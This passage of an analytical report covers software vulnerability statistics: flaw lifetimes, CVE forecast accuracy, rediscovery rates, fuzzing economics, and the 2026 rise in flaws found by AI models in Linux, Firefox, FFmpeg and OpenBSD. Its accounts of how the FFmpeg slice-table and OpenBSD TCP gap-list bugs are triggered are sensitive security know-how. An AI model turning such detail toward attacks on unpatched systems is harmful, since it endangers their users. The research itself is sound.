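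Qu's figures are doubtful evidence that bugs are now found sooner. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and those introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8 years, but Qu warns that a bug from 2022 couldn't yet have lasted ten years. Qu prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022, and considers this real progress. However, the 69% is a share of the bugs found so far, so it will fall as people find more from 2022. The 0% is almost certainly a result of missing records, since developers must have fixed many of the 2010 bugs within months without leaving a record that Qu could use. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, found that only 4% of Linux commits had a "Fixes:" line even in 2015, compared with 15% to 18% from 2019 to 2025.

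Przymus and colleagues found a much longer median of 5.4 years for Linux CVEs. They studied versions that receive fixes for several years, and the records for those versions leave out bugs that developers caught before release. They also counted a flaw once for each version it affected. Their method, survival analysis, can include cases that are unfinished when a study ends, such as a known flaw that still lacks a fix in one version, but not flaws that nobody has found.

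### What better searching found in old Linux code

In the 11 projects, fixed flaws were younger on average than the code as a whole, and in Chromium this gap was growing. Alexopoulos and colleagues took this as a sign that some old code was maturing and had few flaws left to find. They considered that people might not be looking for flaws in that code, but doubted that searchers treated old and very old code so differently.

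In 2026, as AI tools came into wide use, Linux provided a test of this. Beale measured how often developers had to repair an earlier fix, according to the age of that fix:

| Age of the earlier fix | Repairs per 1,000 fixes per year, 2025 | Same rate, May to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 days | 275 | 133 |
| 30 to 180 days | 69 | 72 |
| 180 days to 1 year | 23 | 52 |
| 1 to 3 years | 9.7 | 31 |
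| 3 to 5 years | 4.8 | 11 |
| 5 to 11 years | 2.0 | 6.9 |

The rates had been nearly constant since 2019. They fell with the code's age, roughly in proportion to 1/age, so they halved each time the age doubled. Under Google's exponential formula, they would halve at fixed intervals, and very old code would have far fewer flaws. The slower decline matches Anderson's thermodynamic model, in which discoveries become rarer but never stop. Beale notes that this pattern could arise if some flaws are thousands of times harder to find than others. Part of the decline may also come from developers rewriting or deleting old lines.

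The steady pattern ended in 2026. After adjusting for more complete records, Beale found that by the third quarter developers were fixing Linux code more than six months old at about three times the earlier rate. The increase was larger in older code. Between April and September, ordinary code one to four years old received about 2.5 to 3 times its normal number of fixes, while code five to ten years old received roughly four to six times its normal number. The median age of flaws fixed under a CVE rose from 3.1–3.4 years in 2022–25 to 4.9 years.

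AI-assisted searching is the most likely cause of this rise. About 30% of the fixes to old code in the third quarter were declared as AI-assisted, though Beale calls the evidence circumstantial. The flaws were probably already there, since old commits don't change and changes elsewhere are unlikely to have made so many old mistakes dangerous within a few months. The earlier rates depended on what people could find with the methods they had, and the old code contained many more flaws than those rates suggested.

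If a tool found 30% of the flaws in the mature hypervisor's old code instead of 10%, the year's record would grow from 20 entries to 56, and the flaws found would be older on average.

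## How well forecasts match later reports

A forecast based on that hypervisor's earlier record would have predicted 20 entries for the year, but there were 56. Forecasts of real records can fail in the same way, and they can be tested only by comparing them with later reports. Researchers have done this for the yearly total of all CVEs, for single products and for the separate parts of a program. The simplest forecast repeats last year's count, so a model is useful only if its errors are smaller than that forecast's.

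### Predicting the total from entries already on the way

In *Vulnerability Forecasting*, Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury tried to predict how many CVEs the NVD would publish over the next month, quarter, half-year and year. They had a big advantage because many future entries already have reserved CVE numbers. Organisations reserve a number before they publish the entry, sometimes an hour before and sometimes years. The median wait between reservation and publication was 51 days and the mean was 162.

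One of their methods treats the reserved entries as a queue:

E = (Q + A) × P

E is the number of entries that will be published during the forecast period. Q is the number already waiting, A is the number expected to be added, and P is the share of Q and A combined that organisations publish before the period ends. If 5,000 entries are waiting, 20,000 more are added and 90% are published within the year, the forecast is 22,500. The researchers left out entries that had waited too long, because some from the early 2000s may never be published.

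Another method uses the CVE numbers themselves. Organisations assign them roughly in order, so if number 100 is public, the 99 below it probably exist too. If M is the highest number published so far this year and n is the number of entries published, a standard estimate of how many numbers exist is:

N = M + M/n − 1

With 400 published entries and a highest number of 4,800, the estimate is 4,811. The method works badly in early January, when few numbers have appeared, so the researchers used the previous year's estimate whenever it was higher.

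They tested the methods by making forecasts from past dates, using only data available at the time. There were 72 forecasts, ending at ten-day intervals between September 2018 and September 2020. The paper gives squared errors on a logarithmic scale, and their square roots are roughly the typical percentage errors:

| Forecast period | Best model | Repeating the previous period's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
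| 1 month | 17% | 23% |
| 3 months | 10% | 16% |
| 6 months | 9% | 14% |
| 12 months | 6% | 12% |

The best yearly forecast had about half the error of using the previous year's count as the forecast. The paper's headline figure is 3%, but this seems to be an average over the whole test, in which high and low forecasts may cancel out. Yearly totals are easier to predict than monthly ones because organisations publish vulnerabilities in batches. The NVD gained 243 entries on one day in autumn 2020 and none on some Saturdays, but these swings mostly average out over a year.

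The test was easier than it looks. Yearly forecasts that end ten days apart cover nearly the same year, so only a few of the 72 results are independent. The researchers also picked the best model for each forecast period after seeing the results. The annual total had jumped in 2017, just before the test began, and no jump of that size occurred during the test. For forecast periods of up to six months, the best models used only data from 2017 onwards.

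### Forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026

Forecasts published in advance are a better test. Leverett now leads the forecasting team at FIRST, an international forum of security response teams. FIRST's *Vuln4Cast* code uses a standard time-series model that extrapolates from recent values, recent errors and seasonal patterns.

The available forecast for 2024, from the insurer Coalition, was 34,888 CVEs, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Threat Index Predicts Total Published CVEs to Increase by 25%* (2024). DRJ's *FIRST Releases Vulnerability Forecast for 2025, Predicting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2025) reports FIRST's estimate for 2025 as 45,505, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. The release also gives this as a 470% increase on 2023, which must be a mistake, since the increase would be about 61%. For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking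 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673.

The outcomes below are sums of the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which come from the CVE Program's own records.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Error of the forecast | Error of repeating last year's count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 34,888 | 39,718 | 12% too low | 29% too low |
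| 2025 | 45,505 | 47,801 | 5% too low | 17% too low |
| 2026 | 59,427 | 109,348 by 5 December | 46% too low so far | 56% too low so far |

All three forecasts beat last year's count, and all three were too low.

Coalition's forecast for 2024 was 4,830 too low, and a change in how Linux vulnerabilities are recorded may explain most of that error. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Linux Vulnerabilities Surge 967% in a Year*, Linux's count rose by about 3,000 that year, to 3,329, after its developers began assigning their own CVEs.

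FIRST's 2025 forecast was good, but its accuracy depends on which database is used. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives a total of 48,185, and Leverett gave 49,972 in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Leverett's figure would make the error 9% and put the outcome just inside the top of FIRST's range. A rival forecast in Bitsight's *Stating the Obvious* had a 95% range of 48,675 to 58,956, which includes Leverett's figure but not the Trend Micro or Epoch AI totals. SC Media (2025) reported an estimate of 46,886 that was within 2% of Epoch AI's total, but it was made during the year, when part of the count was already known.

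For 2026, FIRST switched to a method that lets the interval extend further upwards than downwards, because counts are more likely to rise than fall. The switch was right, since if CVEs keep appearing at November's rate, the total will pass even the upper limit around 20 December and finish the year near 124,000. But an interval whose top is almost four times its bottom is of little use to someone hiring staff to install patches. The median wasn't much more informative than a simple extrapolation, since repeating 2025's 20% growth would have given about 57,500.

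FIRST's median forecasts for 2027 and 2028 were 51,018 and 53,289, both lower than its median for 2026. The upper limit for 2028 was nearly 193,000.

### How the 2026 surge overtook a revised forecast

At the end of April the forecast still looked accurate. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 CVEs in the first four months, close to 19,809, a third of FIRST's median for the year. Gamblin, a member of the forecasting team, nevertheless reported that CVEs were running 46% above the February forecast. That comparison uses a yearly total of 43,757, which doesn't match FIRST's published median.

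Gamblin thought most of the growth came from record-keeping. GitHub, which hosts software projects, published 4,313 CVEs in those months, up from 785 a year earlier, as it gave CVE numbers to advisories that had never had them. That increase equals about four-fifths of the net growth in Epoch AI's count. The count for VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin estimated that AI had discovered less than 1% of the year's CVEs so far.

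Gamblin then fitted a new model to daily counts up to 30 April and forecast 65,632 CVEs for the year. FIRST's own revision in June was about 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The later months are a clean test of Gamblin's model:

| 2026 | Gamblin's revised forecast | CVEs published | Excess over the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 28% |
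| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 42% |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 69% |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 123% |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 160% |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 194% |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 208% |

By mid-September the count had passed the forecast for the whole year. Gamblin had warned that the projection assumed no further change in how CVEs were published, and had also predicted that AI searches would start to matter in the second half of the year. The model could not account for that effect because the data since 2020 contained nothing like it.

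The NVD's figures confirm the surge. *Software vulnerabilities published per month* (Poleg) counts 9,919 NVD entries for July 2026, up from 3,933 in July 2025. NIST (2026), the US agency that runs the database, says submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

Record-keeping probably explains less of the growth after April. Flaws rated high or critical made up 45% of Epoch AI's count in April and 46% in November, so minor entries alone don't account for the increase. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* also shows a steep rise in serious flaws that twenty large suppliers reported in their own products. That rise began by February, before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview in April, though Epoch AI notes that the model was already in use before the announcement. AI searches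 are the most likely main cause, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the new record-keeping.

Microsoft's monthly patch counts show how easily such a rise can be exaggerated. WeLiveSecurity (2026) lists 169 CVEs for April, 118 for May, 571 for June and 622 for July. Only 208 of June's were Microsoft's own, and the article doesn't give that breakdown for the other months. The headline figures rose 384% from May to June, but if May's figure covers only Microsoft's own flaws, the comparable increase was 76%. Rapid7 mentions similar gaps in the October 2025 total, which left out 14 browser flaws and many fixes for Microsoft's version of Linux because they had come out separately.

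### Forecasts for a single product

A buyer wants a forecast for one hypervisor, which is much harder to get right. Gamblin's figures for the organisations that assign CVEs roughly illustrate the difference. The last column shows the error from forecasting January to April 2026 by repeating the count for the same months of 2025. The totals in the bottom row are Epoch AI's.

| CVEs assigned by | January to April 2025 | January to April 2026 | Error of repeating the 2025 count |
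| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | 79% too low |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | 59% too low |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | 21% too low |
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | 82% too low |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | 41% too high |
| Patchstack, which covers WordPress plugins | 3,219 | 1,828 | 76% too high |
| All organisations | 15,941 | 20,264 | 21% too low |

Only Linux's count was as predictable as the total, but a year or two earlier it had been the least predictable. A forecast for 2024 that repeated Linux's 2023 count would have been 91% too low.

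Time-series models don't solve this problem. *Vulnerability Forecasting* reviews a comparison by Yasasin and colleagues (2020), who forecast vulnerability counts for individual suppliers and products one to three months ahead. ARIMA models and Croston's method tended to do best. ARIMA models predict the next count from a weighted sum of recent counts and recent errors. Croston's method, designed for records with many empty months, divides the average size of a non-zero count by the average time between such counts. If a hypervisor averages four new flaws in the months that have any, and those months are on average five months apart, the forecast is 0.8 flaws a month, which may be right on average but can't match the count in any single month.

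Yasasin and colleagues didn't recommend one method for all products. They advised against measuring errors as percentages when a record has empty months, because the percentage error is infinite if the forecast is one flaw and none appear. Their test may have been too easy. Leverett and colleagues object that it didn't keep the training data strictly earlier than the test data, so the models may have had information about changes a real forecaster couldn't have known about.

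Two other studies they review did separate the dates, but made the task easier. Pokhrel and colleagues (2017) predicted monthly counts for operating systems in 2016 and added them up. Leverett and colleagues say this isn't the same as predicting the whole year in advance, because the later monthly forecasts used data from earlier in the year. Last (2016) forecast vulnerabilities up to two years ahead, both for groups of products, such as browsers and operating systems, and for all software. The median error for all software was 15%. But Last predicted the running total since records began, most of which is known in advance. If a database has 60,000 entries and gains 7,000, a forecast of 3,500 new entries misses half of them, yet its error in the running total is only about 5%.

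When Leverett and colleagues applied their models to popular products, errors mostly shrank as the forecast period grew, as they had for all software. The one-month forecast for Mac OS X was the least accurate. Its monthly count regularly jumped between 0 and about 150, presumably because Apple publishes many fixes together. In March 2026, for instance, Gamblin recorded 87 Apple CVEs on a single day.

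Most hypervisors have far shorter records than Mac OS X, and chance alone limits how accurately their reports can be forecast. Suppose a product averages ten reports a year, they arrive independently, and nothing about the code or the searching ever changes. The yearly count will be between 5 and 16 in about 19 years out of 20. A forecast of ten, the true average, would typically be wrong by about 3 reports (√10), and no model could do better. Repeating last year's count would typically be wrong by about 4.5 (√20), because that count was partly chance too. Real reports also come in clusters, which makes yearly counts vary more.

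The data for product forecasts may now be getting worse. The NVD's staff aimed to add details such as a list of affected products to every entry, but they fell behind in early 2024 and never cleared the backlog. Since 15 April 2026 NIST has given priority to CVEs that meet certain criteria, such as affecting critical software, and has not scheduled the rest. The best-known kernels and hypervisors may therefore keep fairly complete records, but smaller products could appear to have fewer flaws because nobody has linked the entries to them.

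### Predicting which parts of a program have flaws

In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), Neuhaus and colleagues matched past security fixes in Mozilla's code to the components those fixes changed, to test whether past flaws indicate where the next one will be. They found, to their surprise, that a component with one past vulnerability was generally not likely to have another.

A component's imports from elsewhere in the code were a better guide. When one component was vulnerable, others with similar imports or function calls tended to be vulnerable too, perhaps because they did similar work with similarly risky tools. A predictor based on this pattern identified about half of the vulnerable components, and about two-thirds of the components it flagged were vulnerable. Jimenez and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Linux kernel in 2016 and again found that imports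 and function calls best predicted future flaws.

Most such tests have a serious problem, though, because they train the predictor on labels that a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Researchers usually label each component as vulnerable or clean using everything known when they do the study. Flaws in Linux have an average lifetime of 4.7 years, so many components that looked clean in 2012 contained flaws that people found only later.

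In *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (2019), Jimenez and colleagues tested three prediction methods on 1,898 vulnerabilities in 74 releases of three programs, first with all the labels and then with only those available at each release. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

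| Program | Average score with labels from the future | Average score with labels available at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| OpenSSL | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Wireshark, which analyses network traffic | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The kernel is the most relevant of the three to isolation, and its score fell almost to chance. This is strong evidence against using a kernel's past flaws to decide which parts are safe to leave unexamined. It's weaker evidence against the idea that risky imports matter, since a model can fail to detect a real pattern if the labels available at the time are too incomplete.

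### Why a new search method spoils every forecast

Totals are easier to predict than products because unrelated errors partly cancel out. In early 2026 GitHub's count rose by 3,528 while Patchstack's fell by 1,391. Suppose there are k products of similar size. Each product's count differs from its forecast by a typical proportion s for reasons of its own, and all of them also share a typical error c. The typical error in the total is then:

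error = √(s²/k + c²)

With 100 products, s = 80% and c = 5%, the forecast total is typically off by about 9%, although the forecast for each product is off by about 80%. Adding more products reduces the first term but not the second.

For many years the error shared across products was fairly small, probably because finding flaws depended on skilled people, whose number changes slowly. In 2026 this shared error became the largest one. Sistany reports Chlipala's argument that most software was protected only because experts had limited time and spent it where flaws were worth most. AI removes that limit for many products at once. If a new tool doubles the number of flaws found in every product, a forecast based on old data predicts only half the total, however many products it covers.

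The effect on a single product depends on how many flaws earlier searches missed, which can't be determined from its past counts. Chrome's CVEs rose almost fivefold in early 2026 and Linux's rose by 27%, and no one could have worked out either figure from the product's record in 2025.

Predictions about which parts of a program contain flaws fail for a related reason. The labels in their training data mark where earlier methods found flaws, so a rarely searched component is labeled clean. When developers began using AI tools on Linux in 2026, fixes rose most in code five to ten years old, which had received few fixes until then. A predictor trained on the earlier record would have ranked much of that code among the safest in the kernel.

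## What happens when the same software is searched again

The AI tools that found so many old flaws in Linux were searching code that people and fuzzers had already checked. A second search can indicate how many flaws are left to find, which a single vulnerability record can't do. If it mostly finds the same flaws as the first search, those methods can probably find few others. If the two sets of flaws hardly overlap, there are probably many more to find.

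### When reporting a flaw does more harm than good

Rediscovery happens when two parties independently find the same vulnerability. It matters to security researchers because it affects whether people should report flaws. In the paper that found no clear decline in four operating systems, Rescorla considers the first person to find a flaw. Reporting it leads to a patch, but attackers also learn of the flaw while many customers have yet to install the patch. Rescorla calls the losses from the resulting attacks Cpub.

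If the finder keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, there are no attacks. If a criminal finds it, secret attacks cost Cpriv until a victim notices them. The flaw then becomes public, which adds Cpub. Rescorla assumes the worst, that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is a criminal. If p is the chance of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected cost only if:

p(Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

p has to be above 50% if secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, and above 80% if they do a quarter as much. Rescorla thought secret attacks would probably be much rarer than public ones, which makes the condition hard to meet. But the condition doesn't cover flaws that criminals already know about, where reporting would end attacks under way.

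Rescorla then links p to the number of flaws in the product. If searchers are equally likely to find any of the flaws next, then:

p ≤ flaws found during the product's life / all flaws in the product

Suppose people find 50 flaws in a hypervisor over its life. If it has 1,000 flaws, the chance of rediscovering any given one is at most 5%. If it has 60, the chance could be as high as 83%. Frequent rediscovery is therefore evidence that the software has few flaws in total.

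This inference is weaker when some flaws are easier to find than others. Let q be the chance that a search finds a particular flaw. If two searchers work independently with the same methods, the share of the first searcher's flaws that the second also finds is:

rediscovery rate = Σq² / Σq

In the earlier example, a searcher has a 70% chance of finding each of the product's 100 easy flaws and a 1% chance of finding each of its 1,000 hard ones. Two searchers would each find about 80 flaws, and both would find about 49 of the same ones, so the rediscovery rate is 61% even though the product has 1,100 flaws. Frequent rediscovery shows only that few flaws are easy to find with current methods.

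### How often people find the same flaw

Rescorla considered rediscovery rare enough to leave out of the calculation. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) tested this with Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited people with reporting 182 flaws. At least two people had independently reported 14 of these, or 7.7%. The yearly rate stayed between 6.6% and 8.5%. Microsoft received reports of one flaw on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004, before it released the patch on 13 July.

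Ozment read the finders' public reports and wrote to them to check that they hadn't worked together. The true rate is probably higher than 7.7%, because he could count a second report only if it arrived while Microsoft was still working on the patch, which usually took less than three months. Microsoft may also have failed to credit some repeat reports, and criminals wouldn't have reported their finds. However, Microsoft may have merged two similar flaws into one, which would make the measured rate too high.

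A 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND gives a much lower rate. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-day flaws (ones the supplier doesn't know about) each year. If Microsoft's patches typically took three months and the chance of rediscovery stayed constant, Ozment's 7.7% would become about 27% over a year, nearly five times RAND's figure.

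The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. People who keep a flaw secret want it to last, so they have a reason to choose one that others are likely to miss. Microsoft's list included anything researchers chose to report, however obvious. Extending Ozment's rate to a full year probably exaggerates the gap too, because two people tend to find an easy flaw within weeks of each other, and the hard ones that remain may go years without a second finder. Finally, outsiders can see that someone has rediscovered a secret flaw only if the second finder makes it public.

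Even a low yearly rate of rediscovery produces a high total chance if a flaw lasts long enough. At 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery within ten years is about 44%, so Rescorla's condition holds if secret attacks do at least 1.3 times as much damage as public ones. If the total chance is instead Ozment's 7.7%, they would have to do 12 times as much.

Ozment lists several reasons why two people might find the same flaw, and most of them can apply even when the software has more than a few flaws. The two people may use similar tools, or the part of the program that matters for security may be small. Many people may look for examples of a new type of mistake after hearing about it. Some targets also become popular for a time. Between August and October 2004, people published 22 flaws in graphics libraries.

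### Many copies of one AI model

Two copies of the same AI model are about as similar as two search tools can be. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tries to keep its copies from finding the same bugs. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions and writes a report with a working demonstration. Each copy starts from a different file, so the researchers are less likely to get the same bug hundreds of times. To save money, they first ask the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and they start with the highest-rated files.

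The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) describes a simpler version, a short script that gives the model the same instruction for every file. Repeated runs turn up different flaws because the model's output is partly random and it takes a different route through the code from each starting file. Some researchers were already running loops like this on programs they had examined before and finding handfuls of severe flaws they had missed.

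Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for AI searches, but some signs suggest it is high. Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in autumn 2026. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw before the embargo ended. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

That policy makes sense under Rescorla's condition. If the chance of rediscovery is 90%, reporting a flaw is worthwhile as long as secret attacks do more than a ninth as much damage as public ones. If rediscovery is certain, reporting is worthwhile whenever secret attacks do any damage. But a high rediscovery rate among people who use the same model is poor evidence that a product has few flaws left, since they may all be finding the flaws that are easy to find with that model.

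### What more computing power buys

Before AI models became good at this work, the usual way to search code again was to run a fuzzer for longer or on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much this helps by running two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
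| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 others, including FFmpeg and OpenSSL | AFL | 4 days (90 days for one program) | 10 |

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines instead of running the fuzzers on thousands of them. For example, they counted a discovery made after 64 minutes on one machine as a discovery made after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines lose no time coordinating with one another.

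Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new flaws, so the number of machines needed to find each further flaw grew exponentially. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It switches to 2.5 million, finds five more bugs in a month and fixes them. An attacker using the same fuzzer for a month would then need 250 million machines to find another five, and might find fewer.

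The reason is that some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. If q is now the chance that one random input triggers a particular flaw, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is:

flaws found = Σ[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has one flaw that a fuzzer triggers once in every 1,000 inputs, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Each time the number of inputs doubles, the fuzzer should find about one more flaw. Anderson's thermodynamic model has the same pattern. Reid's *Fuzzing* (2020), a set of notes on the paper, quotes its comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find but each new one takes longer.

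For flaws that the fuzzer could already find, adding machines cut the search time proportionally. With 512 machines, the time to find the same flaws in the test suite fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to about 40 seconds. But the simulation would show this speedup for any program, because it divides the time by the number of machines. The exponential growth in the computing needed to find new flaws is better supported, because it depends on how the discoveries were actually spread over the hours of fuzzing.

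If each further flaw in a hypervisor takes exponentially more fuzzing to find, long fuzzing protects it well against attackers who use the same fuzzer. It's less certain that this pattern holds for mature software. The OSS-Fuzz programs came with collections of starting inputs, and the fuzzer often stopped making progress almost immediately when it used them. Böhme and Falk therefore removed the collections, so their experiment is more like a first search than a repeated one.

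Results also varied among the six larger programs. In Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, which reads a common data format, progress suddenly sped up partway through the 90-day run. A fuzzer that seems to have stopped reaching new code can occasionally start again.

### Old flaws in heavily searched code

Fuzzing on more machines helps little if random inputs almost never trigger a flaw. Carlini and colleagues describe such a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that there are research papers on how to do it. Its decoder for a common video format divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, where the number 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary videos use a handful of slices per frame, but if an attacker makes a frame with 65,536, one of them gets that number. The decoder then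 treats an area outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its own memory.

The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a code change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for 16 years, until Anthropic's Mythos Preview found it. A fuzzer has almost no chance of producing a frame with 65,536 slices, but a model that reads the code can detect that the slice counter might reach the reserved number. The flaw is minor, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

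Mythos Preview also found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. A computer receiving data over TCP can tell the sender which ranges have arrived, and OpenBSD, as the sender, keeps a list of the gaps between them. When a new report arrives, the kernel deletes any gap that has been filled and may add a new one to the end of the list. It checks where the reported range ends but not where it starts.

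That is usually harmless. The machine crashes only if the start point is both before the gap and after the last byte received, which should be impossible. But TCP's byte numbers wrap around to zero after about four billion. If the attacker picks a start point about two billion away from the real data, the kernel's arithmetic overflows and both tests succeed. The kernel then deletes the only gap, tries to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashes. Anyone on the internet could do this to an OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

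The flaw was in OpenBSD for almost the whole period in which Ozment and Schechter found that reports of its original flaws fell by about half. In the 2005 paper on rediscovery, Ozment had fitted two models to an earlier version, OpenBSD 2.2. One gave an estimate of only 4 flaws left after that version's first 30 months, and the other gave 11. His later data includes at least 15 more flaws in that version by May 2002, and he replaced the analysis.

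A thousand runs of the model, costing less than $20,000 in total, found the TCP flaw and several dozen other problems in OpenBSD. The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Carlini and colleagues call this flaw the most critical of those they found, though an attacker can use it only to crash a machine, not to take control of it.

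These examples show that old flaws can survive long searches, but not how many more a better model finds. Carlini and colleagues test this in a more controlled way. They regularly run Anthropic's models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and grade the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 to 5. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a few at levels 3 and 4. It also reached level 5, where the attacker takes complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs.

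With the same number of runs on the same code, the newer model caused a little over twice as many crashes. The increase in the most serious crashes was much larger, which matters more to anyone relying on isolation software.

### Firefox and the missing measure of effort

The increase in Firefox was far greater. After a search with Opus 4.6, Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. In Firefox 150, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities found during its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many. Daily.dev's summary of Mozilla's account lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, so minor flaws don't explain the increase.

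Mozilla changed its search methods as well as the model. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) states that AI-written reports to open-source projects were mostly junk a few months earlier. According to daily.dev, Mozilla built a system on top of its fuzzing equipment that writes and runs test cases to confirm real bugs and discard false ones. Mozilla began with Opus 4.6 and ran many searches in parallel on chosen parts of the code. More searching and better tools probably account for part of the increase from 22 to 271, especially since Mythos Preview caused only about twice as many crashes in Anthropic's own test.

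The choice of what to count may also exaggerate the increase. Carlini and colleagues say they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, the earlier model, and that all of them were real. Presumably most weren't security flaws, but counting every real bug would make that model's total five times as large as counting only security flaws.

These two searches can't show how many flaws Firefox has left. They were too unequal for the removal-capture formula, so the formula gives a negative total. Any estimate depends on what share of the flaws the second search found, which nobody knows. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that developers added no new flaws between the searches. The last column is for a repeat search with the same model and effort.

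| Share of remaining flaws that the second search found | Flaws at the start | Share that the first search found | Flaws left after both searches | Flaws a repeat of the second search would find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 323 | 6.8% | 30 | 27 |
| 50% | 564 | 3.9% | 271 | 136 |
| 10% | 2,732 | 0.8% | 2,439 | 244 |

All three rows fit the published counts exactly. A repeat search would be enough to tell them apart if the flaws were about equally hard to find.

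There is one hint that the first evaluation of Mythos Preview found well under 90% of the flaws present. Daily.dev says that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases, 152 more than the 271 the evaluation found. If those 152 were already in the code and the evaluation missed all of them, it found at most 64% of the flaws. But developers may have fixed some of the 152 before the search or introduced them after it.

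Another way to estimate the share is to give the model code with known flaws and count how many it finds. In 2025, Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on flaws he had found by hand in Linux's file-sharing code, and the model also found a new one (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). But the known flaws in such a test may be easier to find than the unknown ones, since somebody has already found them. A model may also remember a published flaw from its training instead of finding it, as Carlini and colleagues warn.

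### How the Linux totals grew with better methods

In Linux, one team kept finding more flaws mainly by improving its methods. WeLiveSecurity reports a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University, whose team included undergraduates. Using older GPT models, the team found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview had found 479, according to a Washington Post article the team cited, and they concluded that the difference came from Mythos's workflow. When they built similar workflows around three GPT models, their total rose to about 600. It reached about 1,000 after they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

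The growth from 300 to 1,000 suggests the first search missed most of the flaws AI models could find. The numbers are rough, though, and it isn't clear whether each total includes the previous one. The team was also finding flaws faster than it could research them, propose fixes and report them, so outsiders may not have checked many of the 1,000.

The most useful number would be the overlap between the university's flaws and Anthropic's. If two independent searches find n1 and n2 flaws and have m in common, the estimated total is:

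N = n1 × n2 / m

If 150 of the university's first 300 flaws were also among the 479 from Mythos Preview, the estimate would be about 960. If only 15 were, it would be about 9,600. WeLiveSecurity gives no figure for the overlap. An estimate based on the overlap would probably be too low, because both searches used language models, which are likely to find the same kinds of flaw easily.

AI has found some flaws in Linux of a kind that experts rarely find. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found several flaws that attackers could exploit over a network, a kind he had never found before. One was 23 years old. The public record has also grown. TechSpot (2026) describes a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which the number of CVEs fixed per Linux release rises from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

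### Is there an end to the flaws?

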